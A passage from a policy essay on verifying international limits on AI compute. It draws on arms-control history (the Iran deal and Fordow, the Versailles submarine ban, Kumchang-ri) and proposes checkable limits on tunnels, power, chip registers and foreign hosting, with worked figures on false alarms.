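3. The 300 kg of gas would provide about a quarter of a bomb's worth, for 350 SWU. Natural uranium would have to supply the rest, for about 4,050. The total is 4,400 SWU.
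4. At about 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 centrifuges do roughly 4,550 SWU a year.

**4,400 / 4,550 = 0.97 years, or just under 12 months**

The calculation assumes that the waste from natural uranium contains 0.3% uranium-235, and that Iran stops extracting uranium-235 from the enriched gas once the gas is no richer than natural uranium. Other assumptions change the result by a month or two. The same method gives the effect of each cap alone.

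| Low-enriched uranium available | 10,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for a whole bomb | 2 months | 4 months |
| 300 kg of gas | 6 months | 12 months |

Halving the centrifuges doubles the enrichment time, and cutting the uranium stock triples it. Each cap helps by itself because centrifuges and uranium both affect enrichment. In the worked example for AI compute, by contrast, storing chips saves no time until the cavern and power are ready.

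Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day, and instruments measured the enrichment level continuously. The inspectors also monitored workshops that made centrifuge parts, which would have shown whether Iran was secretly assembling a second set of centrifuges.

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. They were disconnected and kept in a hall at Natanz under IAEA seals and cameras, and Iran could use them only to replace broken machines. At the unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium, workers removed the core and filled it with concrete. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said in 2019 that Iran had quietly bought a spare set of the core's tubes beforehand.

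The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, both before Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and for a year afterwards. Iran then exceeded the limits one after another, installing much better centrifuges and enriching uranium to 60%. By 2023 an American defence official put its breakout time at about 12 days. The caps worked while Iran observed them, but they could not remove its knowledge of how to build centrifuges.

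### Early declaration and the Fordow plant

Rules that make states declare construction early leave them free to build but take away the advantage of surprise. The Washington Naval Treaty required each party to tell the others when it authorised a replacement battleship, when it laid the keel and when it finished the ship. The second London treaty, of 1936, went further by requiring a signatory to send the others a new warship's details and then wait four months before laying the keel. Its preamble, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, lists the exchange of information about naval construction among the treaty's aims. Japan had walked out of the conference and did not sign.

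The IAEA's rule on when states must report new nuclear facilities is Code 3.1 of its detailed arrangements with each state. The 1976 wording required a state to send design information for a new facility normally at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the agency's board changed the rule so that the information was due as soon as the state decided to build. Iran accepted the new wording in 2003. In March 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old wording, and the IAEA replied that a state could not change the arrangement alone.

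On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and that their intelligence services had been watching it. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges.

Under the 1976 wording, Iran's lawyers could argue that Iran was early because no uranium had arrived at the plant. The plant began enriching in December 2011, so a declaration in the middle of that year would have been enough. Under the newer wording, Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. By its own account, it made that decision in the second half of 2007, about four years before enrichment began. The newer wording would have given other governments about three and a half years more warning than the 1976 wording.

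The date of the decision was disputed. Iran told the IAEA that, because of military threats, it had prepared several protected sites for various organisations to use in an emergency. It said it gave one of them to the nuclear programme in 2007. Satellite images showed construction at that site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006.

If Iran's account is true, its workers dug the tunnels before anyone had decided to build a nuclear plant there, so even the stricter rule would not have required Iran to report the digging. Inspectors would have had trouble disproving the account even if it were false. An inspector who enters an empty tunnel, as Americans did at Kumchang-ri in North Korea in 1999, learns only that it is empty that day. Fordow is the most worrying of these precedents for AI compute, because Iran turned a general-purpose shelter into a hardened site without breaking the reporting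 timetable it recognised.

Exposure did limit what Iran could do at Fordow. Inspectors entered the site within five weeks of Iran's letter about it, and the 2015 deal later banned uranium there for 15 years. But the site still had the advantage of being inside a mountain. When the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it dropped 12 of its heaviest bunker-piercing bombs on Fordow alone.

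### Submarines under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 forbade Germany to build or acquire any submarine, "even for commercial purposes". Because the ban had no exceptions, inspectors needed to find only one submarine of any kind to establish a violation. Germany evaded the ban by doing the preparatory work in countries that the treaty's ban did not bind.

In 1922 German shipyards set up a design office in The Hague with the navy's secret support. It designed submarines for foreign customers, which shipyards in the Netherlands, Finland and Spain built. German engineers supervised the work, and German crews took the boats out on trials. One boat, completed in Finland in 1933 and later named *Vesikko*, was the prototype for Germany's own small coastal submarines. Germany was also forbidden to have an air force, so German pilots trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union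 from 1925 to 1933.

At home, the navy opened an "anti-submarine school" at Kiel in 1933 to train submarine crews. It also ordered engines and hull sections and stored them near the shipyards. In February 1935 workers in closed sheds began assembling the first boat, *U-1*. Britain and Germany signed a naval agreement on 18 June that allowed Germany to have submarines, and *U-1* entered service 11 days later.

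Allied naval inspectors had left Germany in 1924 and military inspectors in early 1927, so none remained to search the sheds at Kiel. Better searches might not have changed much, because British intelligence knew a fair amount about the German work abroad and the British government chose to negotiate terms for a larger German navy instead of enforcing the ban.

### Why some rules held

The table sets what a rival had to establish under each rule against what happened.

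| Rule | What a rival had to establish | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty on large radars | Size, place and direction | One clear violation, reversed after six years |
| Washington treaty on merchant ships | Changes to a ship, and their purpose | No well-known breach, but Japan prepared naval support ships |
| Washington treaty on Pacific bases | New works at named places | Largely kept until it lapsed |
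| SALT II on spare missiles | Missiles and equipment at launch sites | Not among the violations Reagan listed |
| Iran deal | Kilograms and numbers of machines | Kept until a year after the United States left |
| IAEA early declaration | When a state decided to build | Iran rejected the rule and disputed the date |
| Versailles submarine ban | Any submarine in German hands | Evaded abroad, then abandoned |

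Rules about places and quantities worked better than rules about purposes and decisions. The location of the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was enough for the United States to prove a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, even though American officials misread the Soviets' motive for building it. For the Fordow enrichment plant, inspectors needed to know when Iran's leaders had decided to build it, which cameras could not show.

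A clear rule was not enough, since the submarine ban was the clearest of all and failed completely. The ABM Treaty forbade sending equipment and blueprints abroad, which closed the route Germany had used. More importantly, the Soviet Union wanted the ABM Treaty to survive and gave up an expensive radar partly to save it, whereas Germany wanted to be rid of the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors had imposed. The country best placed to object to Germany's violations preferred to bargain with it. Japan kept to the freeze on Pacific bases while its leaders thought the wider deal was worthwhile, and left the deal when they no longer did.

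Seven rules are too few to separate these causes with much confidence. States are also more likely to accept precise limits and inspectors when they already want an agreement to last, so good relations may explain some of the success that seems to come from the rules. Preparations that nobody discovered would also look like compliance in the historical record.

The rules also differed in what preparations remained when they ended. Japan had hulls ready to become carriers, Iran had centrifuges in a storage hall, and the United States had an exempt radar in Alaska. Guam had no dry dock to reopen or fortress to rearm, because the freeze on Pacific bases had kept the slow construction from starting. When the freeze lapsed, each government still had all the years of building ahead of it.

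## What an agreement could list and how it could be checked

An agreement on AI compute could limit things an outsider can see or count, such as the size of a cavern and the electricity that reaches it, regardless of why the owner dug it. The more successful earlier treaties took the same approach. The table suggests one possible limit for each kind of preparation. These limits do not come from any published treaty text, and they use round numbers to make the problems of checking concrete.

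| Preparation | Possible limit | Main evidence | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | Declare any underground space above 20,000 cubic metres, and new ones before digging; supply no more than 5 MW inside without the rival's consent | Satellite images, visits during construction | The owner's plans; older tunnels that nobody declared |
| Power | Keep no unused supply above 10 MW within 5 km of such a space | Images of lines and substations, visits | A factory's connection that the government could take over |
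| Chips | Register every AI chip; keep uninstalled ones in declared warehouses above ground, up to two months' deliveries | Factory records, random checks, seals and cameras | Chips sold before the register began; separate components |
| Hosting | Declare foreign contracts for more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, with any options to expand; use only exposed sites in countries that accept visits | Contracts, checks on customers, reports from hosts | Unwritten promises |

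### Tunnels

A ban on digging would also stop new metros and hydroelectric plants, so the draft limit allows digging and restricts the power supply inside. With chips as efficient as those at Narvik, 20,000 cubic metres would hold about 30,000 H100-equivalents, but 5 MW would run only about 14,000 of them. Deep mines need more than 5 MW for their hoists, fans and pumps, so the agreement would have to allow exceptions.

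Satellites can photograph heaps of broken rock, new roads and tunnel entrances. Governments also search for underground works with instruments that detect vibrations and other signs in the ground. Scher and Thiergart think such surveys would make it harder to build an underground data centre in secret, but warn that they may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, and only Scher and Thiergart's mentions underground surveys.

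Compliance is easier to check when a project depends on the few suppliers able to do the work. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure-resistant steel hull as a seabed data centre. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the power cables, and a rival could track them because commercial ships broadcast their positions. Watching suppliers would reveal little about a tunnel, which needs only explosives, concrete and ordinary contractors.

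*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their declared designs and also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. The best time to inspect a cavern would be before its walls are lined with concrete, which could cover the entrance to a side passage. Inspectors could also measure the doors, ducts and water pipes.

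The paper treats design checks, satellite images and visits to suspicious sites as supplements, because each covers too little or is too easy to get round. It relies mainly on six other methods:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

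Chip features, data readers and sensors only work where there are chips to monitor, so they provide no information about an empty cavern. Whistleblowers and interviews are also less useful for detecting preparations than for detecting a violation. Technicians who install AI racks underground know what they are installing, but a blasting crew may believe it is digging an archive, and only a few planners may know that the cavern is meant for AI chips.

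### Power

The draft limit on power applies only near declared underground spaces, because a cavern can make little use of a national power surplus without a power line and transformers. Satellites can photograph the line and the substation, and an inspector can read a transformer's capacity from the plate on its side.

Electricity companies' records could reveal a running data centre but might not show preparations for one. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. Anyone with access to the records could look for that pattern, though cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges would also match it. But no power is drawn from a supply that a state is holding in reserve, so inspectors would also need to know how much power the line could carry.

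Small sites are hard to identify even when running. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. This is one reason the draft limit on nearby supply is 10 MW. A lower limit would cover more ordinary connections than inspectors could investigate.

The biggest gap is that power already used by a nearby smelter or other factory could be diverted to the cavern, and no inspector could object to the factory's lawful connection. The agreement could require new caverns to be built at a distance from such users, but it could do little about old mines and hydroelectric plants that already have large power connections nearby.

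### Chips

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories, instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They expect that a state which already had the chips could hide clusters of 5,000 chips and train across many of them. A search would also disturb many data-centre owners who have no AI chips, because more than 80% of data-centre power went to other work when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Some of those data centres run classified government networks.

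Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection gets harder as a site shrinks. Their figures assume that nobody is trying to hide it.

| Number of H100s | Power | What an outside observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large chillers or cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and supermarkets |
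| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |

Koopmanschap and Barten draw partly on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. If a state is actively hiding its sites, they think nobody could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

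Newer chips make this problem worse because they do more computing per watt. At Narvik's efficiency, 10 MW can power the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s, so the largest site that satellites might miss can now hold almost three times as much computing power as the table suggests.

A register of chips avoids some of these difficulties, because inspectors can check a random sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes following chips this way from the factory until their owners destroy them. Suppose the register lists ten million chips, of which 100,000, or 1%, are not where they should be. The chance that 300 random checks find at least one missing chip is:

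**1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%**

Even if just 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need only about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Clerical errors will make some chips appear missing, so a single chip that can't be found would be a reason to check more chips but wouldn't prove a violation.

Random checks of the register would miss chips that were never entered in it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the world's leading AI chips, and that it knows who owns most of the rest but not where they are. They argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Any chips missed in that search would remain a problem for as long as they were useful.

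Stored chips are simple to check if inspectors know where they are. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips stacked on a table are plainly not running, because they need racks, cooling and network equipment to run. Inspectors could use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone had moved the chips, as they did with Iran's spare centrifuges.

The number of stored chips is harder to limit, because even the stock that normally awaits installation is enough for a breakout. So the rule on where chips are stored probably matters more than the rule on their number. If they are in a known warehouse above ground, the rival can see them leave, and can destroy them there if it has to.

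*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a far stricter limit, banning any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. A vulnerability agreement could allow larger groups, since it has to prevent only a breakout large enough to matter. A threshold of several thousand chips would spare universities and small companies, but it would also allow more compute to be dispersed, especially if training across many sites becomes practical.

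### Hosting

Evidence about foreign hosting has to come from the companies and governments involved. The proposals contain little about foreign hosting. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them. Two require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities, and one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists getting host countries to participate as a wider challenge for verification, because those countries could rent their chips to a party that wanted to cheat. It suggests using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. At present, this would depend heavily on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

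The paper also suggests judging who is to blame for a violation by whether the host reports it. A cloud company or host government should notice a violation on its own premises sooner than an international inspector would, so a host that reports it promptly is probably innocent, and one that says nothing may be complicit. The agreement would need to set a deadline for reports, perhaps 30 days, and hosts would need to know who their customers really are, which Malaysia's government is still trying to find out.

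An inspector who sees every contract could still miss the most useful preparation, a minister's private promise to clear other customers out of a data centre for a foreign guest in a crisis. No check on customers would reveal that promise. Practising the move to the data centre would leave more evidence, because the guest would have to lease fast data lines and send copies of its models abroad. If the main host countries joined the agreement, a secret promise would also put the host in breach, which might make its officials less willing to give one.

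### Fifty false alarms for two hedges

Even a good test for hedges will mostly flag innocent projects, because hedges are rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 tunnel projects and two of them are hedges. Inspectors have a test, based on features such as depth and power supply, that catches 90% of hedges and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary projects. On average, it produces:

- **Real alarms:** 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
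- **False alarms:** 998 × 0.05 = 49.9
- **Total:** about 52

A flagged project has only about a one in 29 chance (3.5%) of being a hedge. The test is much better at clearing projects. Each of the 948 projects it does not flag has about a one in 4,700 chance of being a hedge, so inspectors can safely put most of their effort into the 52 it flags.

They could reduce the false alarms by making the test stricter or by applying another test to the flagged projects. The table compares these choices, again with invented figures.

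| Method | Hedges flagged | Ordinary projects flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| Stricter test that catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.5% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 17% |
| Original test, then another equally good one | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |

The stricter test misses half the hedges. Using two tests in a row works much better, but only if they make different mistakes. If both rely on the size of the power supply, both will wrongly flag a mine with large pumps. Combining satellite images with interviews of a project's planners would work better, since planners can still give a consistent account of a mine with unusual pumps.

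The number of false alarms also depends on how many sites inspectors check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of 30,000 sites would raise 1,500 false alarms.

The harm these alarms do depends on the response. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out increasingly severe options, starting with a request for clarification. If that fails, the verifying side could investigate the site more closely, use more intrusive methods, demand that AI computers stop running during the investigation, or impose part of a penalty. Two large governments could handle 52 requests for clarification a year, or one a week, but they would not survive threats to bomb something at that rate for long.

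Pausing construction at a suspicious cavern may be more useful than pausing computing. If the owner stops fitting out the cavern while inspectors investigate, the investigation doesn't use up the rival's time to respond. But a pause would cost an innocent owner money, so the parties would probably need to limit the length of each pause and compensate owners whose projects turned out to be harmless.

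### The empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 the United States suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, was part of a secret nuclear programme. North Korea had frozen its plutonium production under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States. The site was only 40 kilometres from the country's main nuclear centre. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea said the site had a national security purpose but denied that it was nuclear.

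The United States bargained for months to get into the underground site at Geumchang-ri. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* recounts that North Korean officials first described the site as a food store and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. They later accepted food aid instead, and the country received 600,000 tons, worth about the same amount, although Washington insisted that the food was purely humanitarian. The two governments discussed the site in December 1998 and agreed on access in March 1999, and the visit took place that May.

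Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the official account that a team of 14 spent 20 to 22 May at the site and found a large complex of empty tunnels. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the digging was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock. The US government concluded that North Korea had not broken the Agreed Framework. The Acronym Institute reported that when journalists asked whether North Korea had deceived the inspectors, State Department spokesman James Rubin said it had not.

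Another American team returned a year later and found the site unchanged (Washington File, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000).

The visits showed that the tunnels held no nuclear plant in May 1999 or May 2000, but not what North Korea had meant to put there. The Arms Control Association noted that questions remained about whether North Korea had moved equipment before the Americans arrived, and NTI cites critics who pointed out that North Korea could still convert the site later. North Korea's foreign minister came close to describing a hedge when he said that his country's plans for the tunnels would depend on how the United States behaved.

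Finding an empty cavern would prove even less under a vulnerability agreement than in a nuclear inspection. A nuclear inspector can at least report that there is no reactor, but an inspector looking for preparations may have good reason to worry, because the cavern is the part of a hardened data centre that takes longest to build. Inspectors would learn more by recording how wide the halls are, how much power and water could reach them, and whether anything has changed since the last visit.

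At a U.S. State Department briefing in May 1999, Rubin argued that the first visit provided information and that the prospect of further yearly visits would deter misuse. Yearly visits would be too infrequent for AI compute. In the worked example, a state with its power and chips ready can fit out a prepared cavern in nine months, and its rival needs six months to decide and act. Inspectors would therefore have to notice the work within three months. If the cavern were an empty shell that took 12 to 15 months to fit out, visits every six to nine months would be enough.

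An agreement would also have to settle the right of access in advance. A delay as long as the five months between the talks and the visit to Kumchang-ri would use up more than half the time needed to fit out a prepared cavern. The price would be a problem too, because inspecting all 52 flagged projects in the earlier example at $300 million a visit would cost more than $15 billion.

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand to see a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years. A government may hesitate to make such a demand because it could reveal what its spies know, or because the inspection could find nothing and embarrass those involved. Routine visits to randomly chosen declared caverns would avoid some of these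 problems.

### What else inspectors would see

Inspections also create a security risk for the state that allows them. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this risk often prevents arms agreements. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may help its rival to attack. If a state can prove its compliance only by revealing more than is safe, the two sides may be unable to find an agreement they both accept, even if both would prefer to have fewer weapons.

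*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers the risk that a rival could use a list of AI sites to choose targets. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and shielding can reduce the danger. A vulnerability agreement largely removes this problem for declared sites, because the parties want those sites to be open to attack and declare them to give each other a list of targets. Shielding the sites would violate the agreement.

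The parties would not want to open their other tunnels to inspectors. Governments keep missiles, command posts and ammunition underground, and China reportedly has thousands of kilometres of tunnels for its missile forces. Inspectors searching one of these for AI chips could learn things that would help a rival attack the missiles, which would weaken the nuclear deterrence that both countries depend on. But if inspectors stayed out of military tunnels, they could not check whether the limits were being followed there.

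Governments have reason to be wary of inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Inspectors can learn some things without entering a site. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory and checked large vehicles as they left. Scher and Thiergart suggest similar monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres. At a military tunnel, monitors could look for AI racks at the doors, and meters could show whether the outside power lines carried more than 5 MW. But the monitors would also see how often missile launchers came and went. An outside meter would also not register a generator in the tunnel.

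Tunnel inspections would probably reveal more new information about China than about the United States, which keeps many of its warheads on submarines and whose missile silo locations are public. A chip register would burden the United States more, because its companies own most of the chips. The two governments could trade one measure for the other, but it is unclear whether China would exchange information about its nuclear forces for any amount of information about chips.

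### A closed list, a general clause or a commission

A closed list makes clear what is forbidden, and therefore what a state may do instead. If the list covers caverns and generators, a government can arrange foreign hosting. If it covers finished AI chips, a government can store their memory and processors separately. The list also goes out of date even when nobody is trying to evade it. If chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the 5 MW limit has to fall to 3.1 MW after one year, 2.0 MW after two and 1.2 MW after three to allow the same amount of computing. At 1.2 MW, the limit would affect many ordinary fans and pumps.

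A general clause could forbid any preparation to protect or hide AI compute. It would cover every substitute, including those nobody has thought of yet, but a government alleging a breach would have to show the work's purpose. At Krasnoyarsk, the United States could prove the radar's location but not its purpose. A hostile government could also use the clause to object to almost any tunnel its rival dug.

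The parties could instead agree on a list and let a standing commission amend it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions helpful when evidence is ambiguous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the parties can change the limits on training after the agreement takes effect, and only a few need to approve a change, so that they can act quickly. An executive council governs the agreement, and its only members at first are the United States and China.

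If a commission has two members and each has a veto, a state that benefits from a gap in the list can block changes that would close it. The agreement could address this by making the limits tighten automatically unless both governments agree to stop. For example, the 5 MW limit could fall every year. Either government could also have the right to require declarations of an unlisted preparation for a year while the commission decides whether to limit it.

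A general clause could still entitle each government to ask about any project and receive an answer within a fixed time. Only a breach of the list would count as a violation, so a government could ask about an odd feature of a metro line without accusing anyone of breaking the agreement.
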